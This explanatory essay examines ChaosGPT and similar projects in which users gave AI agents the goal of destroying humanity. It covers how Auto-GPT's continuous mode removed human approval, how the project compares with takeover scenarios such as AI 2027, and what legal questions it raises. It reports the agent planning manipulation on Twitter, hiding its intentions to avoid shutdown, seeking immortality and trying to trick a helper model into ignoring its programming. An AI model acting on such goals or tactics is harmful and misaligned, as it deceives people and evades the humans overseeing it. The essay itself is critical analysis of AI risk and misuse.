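# AI agents told to destroy humanity: ChaosGPT, later provocations and what they owe to takeover stories

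## AI agents, takeover stories and the question that connects them

Since 2023 a small number of people have told AI agents to destroy humanity, or have given them personas that call for human extinction. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that a program runs in a loop so it can choose steps, use tools and act on the results. The best-known case is ChaosGPT, from April 2023. A later one is the anti-human manifesto that appeared on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in January 2026. Cases like these are provocation projects, in which somebody gives an agent or a model a hostile goal or persona mainly to amuse, alarm, advertise or make a point.

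The projects borrow from an old kind of story, in which machines turn on the people who built them. Researchers and writers now also publish long, reasoned accounts of how an AI could take control, some with dates and figures, and an obvious worry is that these accounts might give somebody ideas. Provocation projects are one of the few places to check. The people behind them publicly gave real agents hostile goals, so we can examine what they drew on and whether they needed anything more than films already offered.

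### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text, returns text and stops. It cannot open a web page or save a file. To make an agent, a programmer adds a scaffold, an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop and gives it memory and tools. The AI researcher Lilian Weng (2023) describes an agent as a language model with planning, memory and tool use added.

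Auto-GPT was one of the first scaffolds that hobbyists could install. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small video game company, released it on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model Auto-GPT ran on. It soon topped the trending list on GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

To start the loop, the user types in a name for the agent, a description of its role and up to five goals. The documentation for LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models, gives a mild example in which an assistant named Tom has one goal, to write the day's weather report for San Francisco. The scaffold pastes the name and the goal into a long standard prompt. In the version that Weng reproduces, this prompt lists twenty commands, including searching Google, reading a web page, writing to a file, starting a helper agent and sending a tweet. It also sets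 the format of the reply and gives some rules, including one to "pursue simple strategies with no legal complications".

The model's reply has two parts. The first is a set of notes containing a thought, the reasoning behind it, a short list of planned steps, and some self-criticism. The plan serves as the task list, and the model rewrites it on every pass, so Tom's list might start with looking up the forecast and get shorter as the work goes on. The second part is the tool call, which names one command and gives its details, such as the words to search for. The model only writes this call, and the scaffold reads it and runs the search.

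The result of each command goes into the agent's memory. The scaffold then builds the next prompt from the goals, the record of recent steps and the new result, and sends it to the model, which replies with new notes and a new command. The standard prompt lists a short-term memory limit of about 4,000 words and includes an instruction to save anything important to files, which the model can read later. The loop runs until the model issues the command that marks the task as finished or somebody stops the program.

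These early agents were unreliable in 2023. Weng noted that the models struggled to change their plans after an unexpected error, and that much of the agents' code existed only to interpret the models' replies. The user supplies the goal, and Auto-GPT handles a request for a weather report in exactly the same way as a request to end humanity. Any resistance has to come from the model, whose safety training may lead it to refuse, or from a person who is watching.

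In its normal setting, Auto-GPT shows the user each command and waits for approval before running it. Packt's *What is continuous mode?*, part of a manual for Auto-GPT users, explains that continuous mode removes this step. The developers do not recommend the mode. In the AutoGPT user guide (they have since dropped the hyphen), they call it "potentially dangerous" and warn that the agent may run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Continuous mode adds no new commands and doesn't make the model smarter, but it removes the user's one chance to stop an action before it happens.

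The maker of ChaosGPT turned on continuous mode, according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023). In *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, the Center for AI Safety worried more about the loss of oversight over agents like this one than about what they could do at the time.

### Two kinds of takeover story

A popular takeover story is a film, game, novel or common trope in which machines turn on people. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", ends with the robots having killed almost everyone. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network starts a nuclear war against humanity, and the audience learns this from a few lines of dialogue during a chase. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), a peacekeeping program becomes conscious, looks through human history and almost immediately decides on human extinction. These stories spend very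 little time on how a hostile machine gains control of an enormous weapon, because audiences don't come to see that.

A detailed takeover scenario is a published account that explains, step by step and with reasons, how an AI could gain control.

The first, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a forecast in the form of a story. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through dated stages that begin in mid-2025. It gives the computing power used to train each model: about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations for GPT-4, and 4 × 10^27, two hundred times as many, for the fictional Agent-1. It also estimates how much faster OpenBrain's research goes with AI help (50 percent, by early 2026) and how well the company could protect its models from theft. The story has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race", and humanity dies in the "race" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on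 about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The second is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025 to argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The middle part of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company named Galvanic. The details a film would leave out are mostly about the machine's inner workings. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* collects some of these passages. Sable runs for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do the computing for AI models. It reasons in long strings of numbers instead of English and produces more than a trillion of them. If each string were worth one word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all.

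The third, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, is older. Published in 2022 by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, it tells of an experimental AI at a fictional technology company that escapes and takes over within days. The section headings give the time elapsed: one second, one minute, one hour, one day, one week. Gwern set out to use only effects already known from machine-learning research, so the story ties the AI's growing abilities to particular findings. It also puts a time on each stage. No film attempts to do both.

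Takeover scenarios are detailed partly so that readers can disagree with something definite. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that gaming things out yields specific hypotheses, which are worth having even when a particular one is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares make a weaker claim for their story. In *Resources for Part II*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, they say that it isn't a prediction, and that a chain of individually plausible choices soon becomes improbable as a whole. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, on the same site, they write that they slowed the plot down on purpose because a faster takeover would have felt less believable, though they thought it would have been just as realistic. The detail in these scenarios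 serves an argument and is not evidence that the path would work, still less that a hobbyist could follow it.

People also mix the two kinds of story in practice. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* accompanies a 40-minute video that retells the Sable story, and its makers cut or simplified several of the book's technical points to fit the time. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat (2025) asked *AI 2027*'s lead author near the start, "When will Skynet be fully operational?", referring to the computer network in *The Terminator*. Someone could easily pick up the gist of a detailed scenario this way and retell it in a form that looks just like a film plot.

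Most of the detailed takeover scenarios that are now famous appeared too late to have inspired ChaosGPT. The ChaosGPT video went up on 5 April 2023, according to the internet-culture site Know Your Meme, six days after the release of Auto-GPT. *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, and the Sable story followed that September.

Gwern's story and Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2021 scenario both appeared early enough to have influenced ChaosGPT. But *AI 2027* credits Kokotajlo's scenario with predicting developments such as export controls on chips and training runs costing $100 million, which would be little help to anyone planning to destroy humanity. The dates can't rule out any of these texts as an influence on the 2026 projects, because all of them were online by then.

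### What a text could supply

What, then, could a detailed text give to a person who sets an agent a destructive goal? There are five candidates.

- A motive, which is a reason to want the thing done at all. It might be contempt for humanity, or a wish to warn people by frightening them.
- A goal, meaning the words that go into the blank in the form.
- A plan, or an ordered set of steps from the present situation to the goal.
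- A method, which is the practical knowledge needed to carry out one of those steps.
- Attention to a possibility. Somebody may have the means and the inclination to do a thing and simply never have thought of it, or never have thought it worth trying.

These are worth distinguishing because people who worry about detailed scenarios usually worry about plans and methods, while a provocation project can be carried out with much less. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made some similar distinctions in his work on information hazards, the risks that arise from spreading true information.

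The relevant measure for each of the five is the text's marginal contribution, which is how much it adds to a person's chance of doing harm beyond what they already had from other sources. Suppose the maker of an agent had read every scenario in print and then typed in "destroy humanity". The scenarios would still have contributed almost nothing to the goal, since any of the films would have supplied those two words. An agent's use of a method that appears in one scenario and nowhere in popular culture would be much better evidence of a contribution. Attention is the hardest of the five to trace, because a person who got the idea from a long report may well type the same sentence as someone who got it from a trailer.

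A takeover scenario could also shape an agent's plan without its maker having read it, because Auto-GPT asks its user for a goal and the model writes the plan. The text might be in the model's training data, or the agent might find it in a web search. Gwern's plot depends on the first route. The AI reads web text about a villainous AI named Clippy and begins to wonder whether it is Clippy. Whether text influences models this way is a real question, but it is separate from what the maker took from the text, and a plan shaped by either route would show nothing about that.

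### Deliberate and accidental cases

Provocation projects, in which a person asks an agent for destruction, differ greatly from cases where an agent does harm during ordinary work, for example by misreading an instruction or taking a shortcut its user would never have allowed. The warning in the AutoGPT guide covers accidental harm too. The most extreme version of such harm is the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth to make more of them. Vice drew the same contrast in its article on ChaosGPT, noting that AI theorists had mostly worried about extinction as a by-product of some innocuous task, while ChaosGPT's user had asked for it directly.

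All three of the detailed scenarios above are accident stories. Nobody at OpenBrain, Galvanic or the company in Gwern's story wants anyone dead. A good part of each account therefore explains how an AI built for profit or research could end up with aims that nobody chose, and why the people in charge fail to notice in time. The maker of a provocation project can skip all of this by entering a hostile goal in a form. Anything such a person took from a detailed scenario would have to come from the rest of it, which describes what the AI does once it is hostile.

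The Center for AI Safety raised another reason, in connection with ChaosGPT, to consider the deliberate cases separately. If someone eventually builds an AI capable of severe harm, it takes only one person to ask for that harm, however sensible everyone else is. This is called the unilateralist's curse.

Personas make it somewhat harder to separate deliberate provocations from accidents. A user may write a sinister character as a joke, and the agent may go further than the joke required. The sensible test is what the person asked for, not what the agent did. If an agent told to tidy a database wrecks it, that is an accident, even if the result is far worse than anything ChaosGPT did, and it has no bearing on whether takeover stories give people ideas.

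## What ChaosGPT was told to do and what it did

Almost all the evidence about ChaosGPT comes from two YouTube videos, a Twitter account and the journalists who described them in April 2023. One anonymous person ran the channel and the account, and so chose what everyone else saw. The first video, *ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity*, went up on 5 April. It lasts about 25 minutes and shows the agent's text output as it works.

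### The instructions

The video opens with the words "Continuous mode: Enabled" and the developers' warning against the mode, which ends "Use at your own risk." Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) quotes the warning in full. It was stock text, though it looks like a dramatic touch in a video about destroying humanity. Almost the same words appear in *Auto GPT*, an early copy of the program's instructions on GitHub.

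Auto-GPT then needed a name, a role and some goals. The maker described the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. There were five goals, each with a sentence of explanation:

- Destroy humanity, because the AI sees people as a threat to its own survival and to the planet.
- Establish global dominance, by gathering as much power and as many resources as it can.
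- Cause chaos and destruction, which the AI enjoys, either for amusement or as an experiment.
- Control humanity through manipulation, using social media and other channels to work on people's emotions and brainwash followers.
- Attain immortality, by making sure that it continues to exist, copy itself and evolve.

The AI is supposed to be defending itself, protecting the planet and having fun, motives that don't fit together very well. The goals also conflict, since an AI that had destroyed humanity would have nobody left to control, and the list doesn't make clear which goal matters most. It contains almost nothing about how to achieve them. The one practical hint is the fourth goal's mention of social media, which is where the agent ended up.

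### The first video

The agent's first note was "I need to find the most destructive weapons available to humans", which it said would let it work out how to use them. Futurism, a technology news site, quotes the three-step plan that followed: search Google for the most destructive weapons, analyse the results and write an article about them, and design strategies for including the weapons in its long-term planning. Under "criticism", where the agent commented on its own plan, it noted that it would need help from other GPT agents.

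The note was about weapons "available to humans", but the agent searched only for "most destructive weapons". It learned from a news article that the most destructive weapon ever detonated was the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. This correctly answered the search but didn't help the plan, because the bomb had been destroyed in that test more than sixty years earlier.

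The agent recorded what it had found and moved on to publicity. Vice quotes it as saying that it tweeted about the bomb "to attract followers who are interested in destructive weapons". In The Decoder's slightly longer account, the agent reasoned that it would first need more power to have such a weapon, that manipulating people was the best way to get power, and that Twitter was a good place to manipulate them, provided the agent stayed within the law.

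That last condition is odd for an agent whose goal is to kill everyone. It most likely came from Auto-GPT's standard prompt, which includes the rule about avoiding "legal complications". The maker's goals went into the same prompt as the rule, and the model tried to follow both.

In its first tweet, ChaosGPT called the Tsar Bomba the most powerful nuclear device ever created and asked "what would happen if I got my hands on one?" It began the second with "Human beings are among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and added that humanity must be eliminated. In its notes, the agent wrote that a claim like this would stir people's emotions and make them easier to persuade.

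Later in the video, ChaosGPT started a helper agent that ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to do more research on deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then made a plan to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. When this failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google on its own.

So the main model complied and the helper refused. The main model had been given a villain's role, whereas the helper may have received little more than a request about weapons. That could explain the difference, but it is only a guess. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of how AI could cause a disaster, says the project "bypassed the AI's safety filters". That seems too strong. The press reports describe a person giving the agent a role and some goals, and don't mention any trick for defeating a filter. The only deliberate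 attempt they describe to get round a model's safety training is ChaosGPT's unsuccessful attempt on its helper.

Some of the coverage also made the weapons search sound more practical than it was. Futurism wrote of an attempt to "source nukes", and Vice described an agent that had decided to incite nuclear war. In the output they quote, the agent reads about a bomb, posts about it and intends to make plans, but it doesn't try to buy, build or steal anything.

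### How many people it reached

When Vice first reported on the project, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world was two tweets from an account that had 19 followers and followed only OpenAI. Within a week, the tweet about the bomb had more than 160 likes, and the one about eliminating humanity had more than 400.

The video did far better, with more than 105,000 views by 12 April, according to Inquirer Technology, and over 119,000 in its first week, according to Know Your Meme. The number of followers also rose, to around 2,600 by Vice's second report and later to about 10,000. But Vice and the entertainment site Dexerto had both covered the project on 7 April, which explains the growth at least as well as anything the agent wrote.

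### The second video

The following week the maker posted another video, *ChaosGPT: Hidden Message*, which shows the agent ranking its goals by feasibility. The agent decided to start with "the goals that are more achievable", according to Harrison Dupré's *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*.

The agent assessed the goals in turn. Destroying humanity might take power and resources that it did not have. Global dominance was "inefficient", because it needed a lot of resources and could fail for unforeseen reasons. Chaos and destruction might be easy to cause but would bring it no closer to its final aim. Manipulation was possible with its "present resources".

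This is the most sensible passage in the record, because the agent finally compares its goals with its abilities. The discovery isn't very impressive, though, since the maker's explanation of the manipulation goal had already named social media and the agent had been tweeting since the first day.

The new plan had four steps. The agent would analyse the comments on its earlier tweets, reply with a new tweet to encourage supporters, research manipulation techniques, and then use social media and other channels to win people over. It would therefore start recruiting before researching how to do it. In another passage the agent again put the research after the tweets, so the order was not a slip.

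Its output also included a warning to itself to keep its methods legal and avoid exposure to authorities who might shut it down. Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’* quotes a note in which the agent praises Twitter as a place to manipulate people "while attempting to conceal my true intentions". Its account then tweeted that the masses are easily swayed, with hashtags for domination and control. It told one user that humanity was doomed and promised another a reward "under our rule". From 9 April it tried to recruit internet personalities.

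None of this seems to have persuaded anybody. By the time of Vice's second report, the account had more than a hundred times its original number of followers, but its tweets were getting fewer than a hundred likes each. The first two tweets had done better, perhaps because news sites had reprinted them. Harrison Dupré found more derision than praise in the comments and guessed that most of the followers had come to watch.

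### The end of the Twitter account

The evidence about how the account ended is weak. In *ChaosGPT*, a discussion thread on OpenAI's community forum, one participant said that Twitter had banned it, but gave no date or reason for the ban. The participant thought the account was obviously a joke and should have been left alone. The account was still posting when Inquirer Technology wrote about it on 12 April, so any ban must have come later.

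Without a statement from Twitter or the maker, the reason for the account's removal is unknown. Twitter may have objected to the threats against humanity, or it may have had another reason, such as the account's automated, unsolicited messages to strangers.

### GPT-3.5 or GPT-4?

Journalists also disagreed about which model ChaosGPT ran on. The Decoder reported that it was GPT-3.5, while NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that it was GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The video's description doesn't settle the question. It calls ChaosGPT a modified version of Auto-GPT that uses OpenAI's official API, a paid service that gives other programs access to the company's models, and both models were available through it.

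The claim that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-4 rests largely on Auto-GPT's association with that model. Fox News described Auto-GPT as an application "spotlighting the capabilities" of GPT-4, and Futurism introduced ChaosGPT's maker as a user of a project to make GPT-4 autonomous. Both descriptions are about the scaffold and don't show which model the maker had connected to it on 5 April. A reporter could easily have inferred from Auto-GPT's link to GPT-4 that ChaosGPT used it too. NDTV's account has other problems, since it calls ChaosGPT a modified version of OpenAI's chatbot and attributes the five goals to "experts". A participant in the forum thread thought the agent used "mostly GPT-4" but didn't say how they knew.

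Early instructions on GitHub describe a mode of Auto-GPT that used only GPT-3.5, for the many people who had no access to GPT-4's API that April. The AI blogger Zvi, in *On AutoGPT*, also described GPT-3.5 as the version for people without that access. ChaosGPT's maker could therefore have run the whole project on the older model.

A third possibility is that ChaosGPT used both models. According to Packt's manual, Auto-GPT's default setup has a "smart" model, GPT-4, and a "fast" one, GPT-3.5-turbo, which handles the agent's thought process. The manual came out after the video, so the default may have been different in early April. If it was the same, GPT-3.5 wrote most of the notes that viewers found sinister, even if the maker had access to GPT-4.

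The accounts agree only that the helper ran on GPT-3.5. For the main agent, The Decoder's claim is at least about the run itself, and a mixture of the two models would also fit what we know about the software. The claim that the main agent used GPT-4 alone is the weakest of the three. If GPT-3.5 produced most of the reasoning, ChaosGPT isn't even a good guide to what a hostile agent could have done with the best public model of the time.

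### The maker

The April coverage does not name ChaosGPT's maker. Vice calls them an anonymous programmer, and Inquirer Technology calls them an anonymous YouTuber. They had access to OpenAI's API and could install Auto-GPT. That took some technical confidence but no expertise in AI, because Auto-GPT was free and anyone could run it on a laptop.

It is also unclear how much programming they did. The video's description calls the agent a "modified" version of Auto-GPT, but the only change the reports describe is the new role and goals. The Decoder notes that Auto-GPT's usual purpose was to develop a business. Anyone could type in a different purpose without changing the code.

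Inquirer Technology suggests that the maker was curious whether ChatGPT could destroy humanity. It doesn't say where or when the maker said this, so the claim may be the reporter's way of starting the story. The coverage contains no interview with the maker and no statement of purpose.

ChaosGPT's maker clearly wanted an audience. They gave the videos titles that would attract clicks, opened a Twitter account in the agent's name, linked to it from the first video and published the agent's supposedly secret plans. Somebody who hoped the plan would succeed would have had good reason to keep quiet about it, so a sincere attempt to end humanity seems very unlikely. We can't tell from this behaviour whether the project was a joke, an advertisement or a warning, because all three would have looked much the same from outside.

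One forum participant asked how anyone could know that ChaosGPT was running at all. The maker could have cut the recording, written some of the tweets by hand or restarted the agent whenever it did something dull. But the output has Auto-GPT's standard headings, and the agent fails in ways that other users of the program would have recognised. The simplest explanation is that the run was real and the maker picked the parts worth watching. If so, the agent was probably even less effective than the videos suggest.

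### Why it got no further

The plan was shallow. Its first step was a single search, its second was a piece of writing, and its third was to make more plans. It had no steps for getting from knowing about a nuclear weapon to having one, which is where all the difficulty lies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lists the inability to form long-term plans first among the reasons that ChaosGPT was "merely a warning".

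Other people had the same trouble with Auto-GPT when they gave it harmless goals. Zvi reported in April 2023 that it tended to get distracted or confused, get caught in loops and leave things half-finished, and that it had so far accomplished almost nothing beyond some market research. Fast Company found that such agents often struggled to keep the model focused on an objective. ChaosGPT's drift from nuclear weapons to gaining followers looks like an example. The closest thing to a loop in the reports is its return to Google after the helper refused, although its maker would have had good reason to leave out repetitive parts.

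Poor memory made all this worse. The title of the first video advertises memory, but Auto-GPT's short-term memory was small and lost older steps unless the agent had saved them. An agent that has lost the record of a failed attempt may well repeat the attempt. The Center for AI Safety noted that agents like this one repeated their mistakes.

The self-criticism did not help much either. The same model wrote the plan, the criticism and the next command, and no other part of the program checked whether the command reflected the criticism. So ChaosGPT could write that it should hide from the authorities and still keep announcing its plans on Twitter.

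ChaosGPT could browse the web, read and write files, talk to other GPT agents, run code and reach the public through Twitter. Most of these abilities only move text around, but running code is different because a program can in principle do anything its computer can do, including attack other computers. A worried participant in the forum thread suggested that ChaosGPT might break into a country's nuclear weapons systems. Another replied that such systems have passwords and that the agent had no advantage over an ordinary hacker.

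Judging by this run, the second participant was right. In practice, ChaosGPT could search, take notes and post. The reports don't describe it running code against any target, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lists hacking among the things it couldn't do. It had the tool but lacked the skill to do anything dangerous with it.

ChaosGPT also couldn't protect itself. Immortality was one of its five goals, and continuous mode could in theory let it run forever, but it had no way to copy itself to another machine. It depended on a program its maker had started and a model OpenAI controlled, so the maker could have ended it by closing a laptop, or OpenAI could have cut off the maker's access.

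## Joke, warning or offence: how ChaosGPT was judged

Some people who watched the ChaosGPT video in April 2023 laughed, some thought the maker had done the public a favour, and at least one wanted the maker prosecuted. They mostly agreed that the agent was feeble, but disagreed about whether that made the project acceptable and what would happen when somebody tried again with a better model.

### The joke

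A user who posted the video on Auto-GPT's Discord server added, "This is not funny." Vice quoted the remark and replied, "For now, at least, I have to disagree." Futurism mocked the agent, describing it as going back to Google with "its tail between its legs" after its helper refused to cooperate.

Participants in the *ChaosGPT* thread on OpenAI's forum called it clickbait, though entertaining and a bit disturbing. They compared the agent to Professor Chaos, a small boy's supervillain alter ego in the cartoon *South Park*. One participant thought it was making all the classic villain's mistakes because the model had learned from a lot of text about film and cartoon villains, whereas real villains don't usually try to take over the entire world. Another thought the agent was closer to a troll bot than a hacker.

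Even some people who took AI risk seriously found the video reassuring. One commenter on a forum about that risk had expected ChaosGPT to meander without making progress toward its goal, and thought it did even worse. The commenter took this as some evidence that nobody would reach human-level AI by connecting language models together.

People who saw ChaosGPT as a harmless joke were claiming both that its maker meant no harm and that the agent could do none. Both claims look right for April 2023, but the second was never going to stay true for long. The reassured commenter admitted this, saying that the agent could at least make plans, however bad, and that in five years its successors might be as far ahead of it as modern image generators are of the early ones. Agents have since become far more capable, so anyone who repeats the joke can't count on the agent to fail.

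Another commenter objected to the joke itself, saying that people were learning to tell an AI to hurt everyone and then laugh at how badly it did, when they should respond with outrage. The objection has some merit, because if the joke becomes a habit, people will try it on each new model with no advance warning of which one makes it dangerous.

### The warning

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought ChaosGPT helped answer the common question of why an AI would ever want to destroy humanity. One answer is that somebody will tell it to. Mowshowitz argued that however stupid an instruction seems, it will be among the first things people try, and some of them will make it worse on purpose.

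Mowshowitz was nevertheless glad that people were building agents while the models were still weak. If everyone had held back while the models improved for years as programs that only answer questions, the first person to put one in a loop would have immediately had a very capable agent. Mowshowitz called this danger an "agent overhang". If people build agents at every stage, the agents' abilities grow more gradually, and small early failures can warn people while there is still time to correct course. Mowshowitz also wanted people to run experiments at each stage to find out how much damage an agent could do.

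This argument assumes that people will build agents whatever anyone says. One reader complained that the main evidence for the assumption was Auto-GPT itself, and that nobody had tried hard to prevent it. AI safety researchers had disapproved of agents for years but weren't calling for a ban. The complaint was fair, but the assumption has held up well, since agents are now ordinary commercial products.

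Another commenter thought some agents would serve as better warnings than others. An agent like ChaosGPT depends on a company's servers for every step, so the company can stop it by blocking its access. Nobody has that power over a model that people can download and run themselves. The first serious incident with such a model might come too late to be a warning.

ChaosGPT alarmed some people. One commenter was shocked to realise that they had been worrying about elaborate scenarios in which an AI hides its aims from its makers, when some fool could just tell an agent to destroy the world. Another replied that researchers had long understood this, though seeing somebody do it may have been new. But the same video had reassured other viewers. A weak agent's failure is little evidence of what a strong one would do, so people's reactions probably depended on what they already believed.

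ChaosGPT may also have drawn attention to the wrong danger. One commenter argued that it was no more dangerous than Auto-GPT told to make cookies, because the real problem is what a powerful agent does on the way to any goal. Another agreed, saying it would have been more alarming if an agent had decided to destroy humanity as a step towards something harmless. I think the cookie argument goes too far because, unlike a capable agent told to make cookies, one told to kill people is dangerous even if nothing goes wrong.

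Researchers mostly treated the project as a preview of misuse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks and others, discusses it in a section on people who deliberately release dangerous agents, and calls it "a glimpse into the risks that more advanced rogue AIs could pose". The paper also lists people who might want to do something similar, including workers who have lost their livelihoods to automation, people who believe AI is humanity's rightful successor, and people so attached to a chatbot that they want it to be free. ChaosGPT is weak evidence of how many of them would do so in earnest, because its maker typed in a hostile goal and then made a show of it.

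*Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey of safety risks, calls ChaosGPT a "notable example" of an agent that carries out harmful commands. It also repeats the doubtful claim that the agent got round the model's safety barriers. That claim may well have come from Hendrycks and his co-authors, whom the survey cites just before this passage. The survey adds that ChaosGPT tried to communicate with other AIs "to harm humanity", which overstates one unsuccessful conversation with a helper.

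*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats ChaosGPT more carefully, using it to show that the line between accident and misuse is blurred. Most of the survey's other examples are failures that arose within the system. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for instance, told an engineering student that it would probably choose its own survival over the student's. ChaosGPT was hostile because a user had asked it to be. The distinction is useful, but the survey describes the project as "perhaps intended as a joke" and, a few lines later, refers to "the malicious user". A person can type a malicious instruction without being malicious, so anyone who wants to punish ChaosGPT's maker has to decide whether the maker meant harm.

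### Does the unilateralist's curse apply?

The Center for AI Safety was right that it takes only one person to ask a dangerous AI to do harm, but it called this the unilateralist's curse, which has a narrower meaning. The term comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which is about people who mean well.

In their model, any one of several people can take an action that would affect everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each will act only if they think the action would do more good than harm. Their estimates contain random errors. Most of them may correctly judge a harmful action to be harmful, but it goes ahead if even one of them is too optimistic.

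If each of *N* people judges independently and has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the errors in their estimates are normally distributed and the true harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. Each person then has about a 16 percent chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one person acts is about half with four people and about 97 percent with twenty.

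The same formula works for people who want to do harm, if *p* is the chance that a given person would ask for it. If each of a million users has a one-in-a-million chance of asking, the probability that at least one does is about 63 percent. This is presumably the newsletter's point. But Bostrom and colleagues stress that the risk in their model "is not caused by self-interest", and the difference between mistakes and malice matters beyond the definition.

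Honest mistakes become rarer as the harm becomes more obvious. If the harm is four times the typical error in estimating it, a well-meaning person misjudges it only about 3 times in 100,000. Hardly anyone would destroy humanity because they had overestimated the benefits. Somebody who wants a catastrophe isn't making that mistake, and may find the plan more attractive as the harm grows.

The remedies differ too. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share information, allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic in the group, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. These measures assume that people will hold back once they see they may be wrong. They would not stop someone who wanted to cause harm, and sharing information might even help that person. For such people, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose limiting access to dangerous models, checking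 who the customers are, and improving the detection of misuse.

Unlike the newsletter, Hendrycks and his co-authors also keep the two problems apart. They describe malicious people as the clearest case of the danger from acting alone. Their separate example of a research team that releases a biology model in the hope of saving lives is a proper case of the unilateralist's curse.

So the term doesn't fit a person who asks for harm, but it might fit ChaosGPT's maker, who probably didn't want any. If the maker ran the agent as a public warning and misjudged the risk, a well-meaning person did something that more cautious people would have left alone. If the maker ran it only for fun or for clicks, they weren't acting for the common good and the model doesn't strictly apply. A closer comparison might then be Thomas Austin, one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, who released a dozen or two rabbits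 in Australia in 1859. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting.

### Was it a crime?

The commenter who wanted the maker prosecuted thought that telling even a weak agent to destroy humanity should be clearly out of bounds, and perhaps count as attempted terrorism. A participant in the OpenAI thread wanted ChaosGPT shut down immediately if there was "even the slightest chance" that it would succeed. They suspected that its silly interest in the Tsar Bomba was a trick to make it seem harmless. Because of the project, they had also changed their mind and now supported a proposed six-month pause in AI development.

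A standard of "the slightest chance" would rule out almost every agent, including the one making cookies. Criminal law generally requires more, both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, according to Just Security's guide to criminal liability and generative AI. To convict ChaosGPT's maker of attempting to kill people, a prosecutor would have to show that the maker intended people to die. The typed goal is evidence of that intent, but the clickbait titles and the published secret plans suggest otherwise.

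If the maker had been completely sincere, the certainty of failure would not necessarily have been a defence. Someone who pulls the trigger of a gun without knowing that it is empty can still be guilty of attempted murder. But many American states also require a substantial step towards the crime, and looking up a famous bomb is hardly one. The Model Penal Code, which many states have borrowed from, also allows a court to reduce or dismiss a charge if the attempt was so unlikely to work that neither the act nor the person was a public danger. ChaosGPT would be a strong example of such an attempt.

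Recklessness is a more promising charge, because it doesn't require a wish to do harm. One commenter thought existing law already covered the case, and compared the maker to somebody who rolls a boulder down a hill. If the boulder kills a person, that is manslaughter, and if it could have but didn't, it is reckless endangerment. The commenter saw no reason to treat software differently, and thought it was enough that the person should have known of the danger. That standard is closer to negligence, since recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway.

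Either way there has to be a real danger, and in 2023 there was almost none. Giving the same five goals to an agent that could break into computers might well be reckless, even as a joke. The case would then depend on what the agent could do and what its maker knew about it, which seems to me a better test than how frightening the goals sound.

A platform can close an account without proving intent or danger. If Twitter did ban ChaosGPT, it cut off the agent's main way of reaching the public. The joke may have been obvious to people on OpenAI's forum, but moderators can't easily check what the person behind an account intends. They could enforce a rule against threats or automated spam without knowing. However, the maker of a banned agent can open another account or switch to a model that runs on a home computer.

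In the United States, platform rules may also affect whether an agent is breaking the law. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes a ruling under a computer fraud law that rejected, for now, the argument that an agent always has its user's permission to use a platform. By June 2026, the resulting injunction was on hold pending an appeal. An agent that hides its identity or ignores a platform's restrictions could therefore cause legal trouble for its user, whatever its goal.

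A recent American order comes close to covering ChaosGPT, but it does not apply to a user whose agent only searches Google and tweets. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed by the president in June, directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data illegally for criminal purposes. The order creates no new crimes, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation notes in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It relies on existing laws, including those against computer fraud and wire fraud.

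The closest match is the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (Texas Legislature, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm somebody else or commit a crime, and it provides for civil penalties. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the act applies to those who develop or deploy AI systems as well as those who do business in Texas, so a hobbyist would not obviously be exempt.

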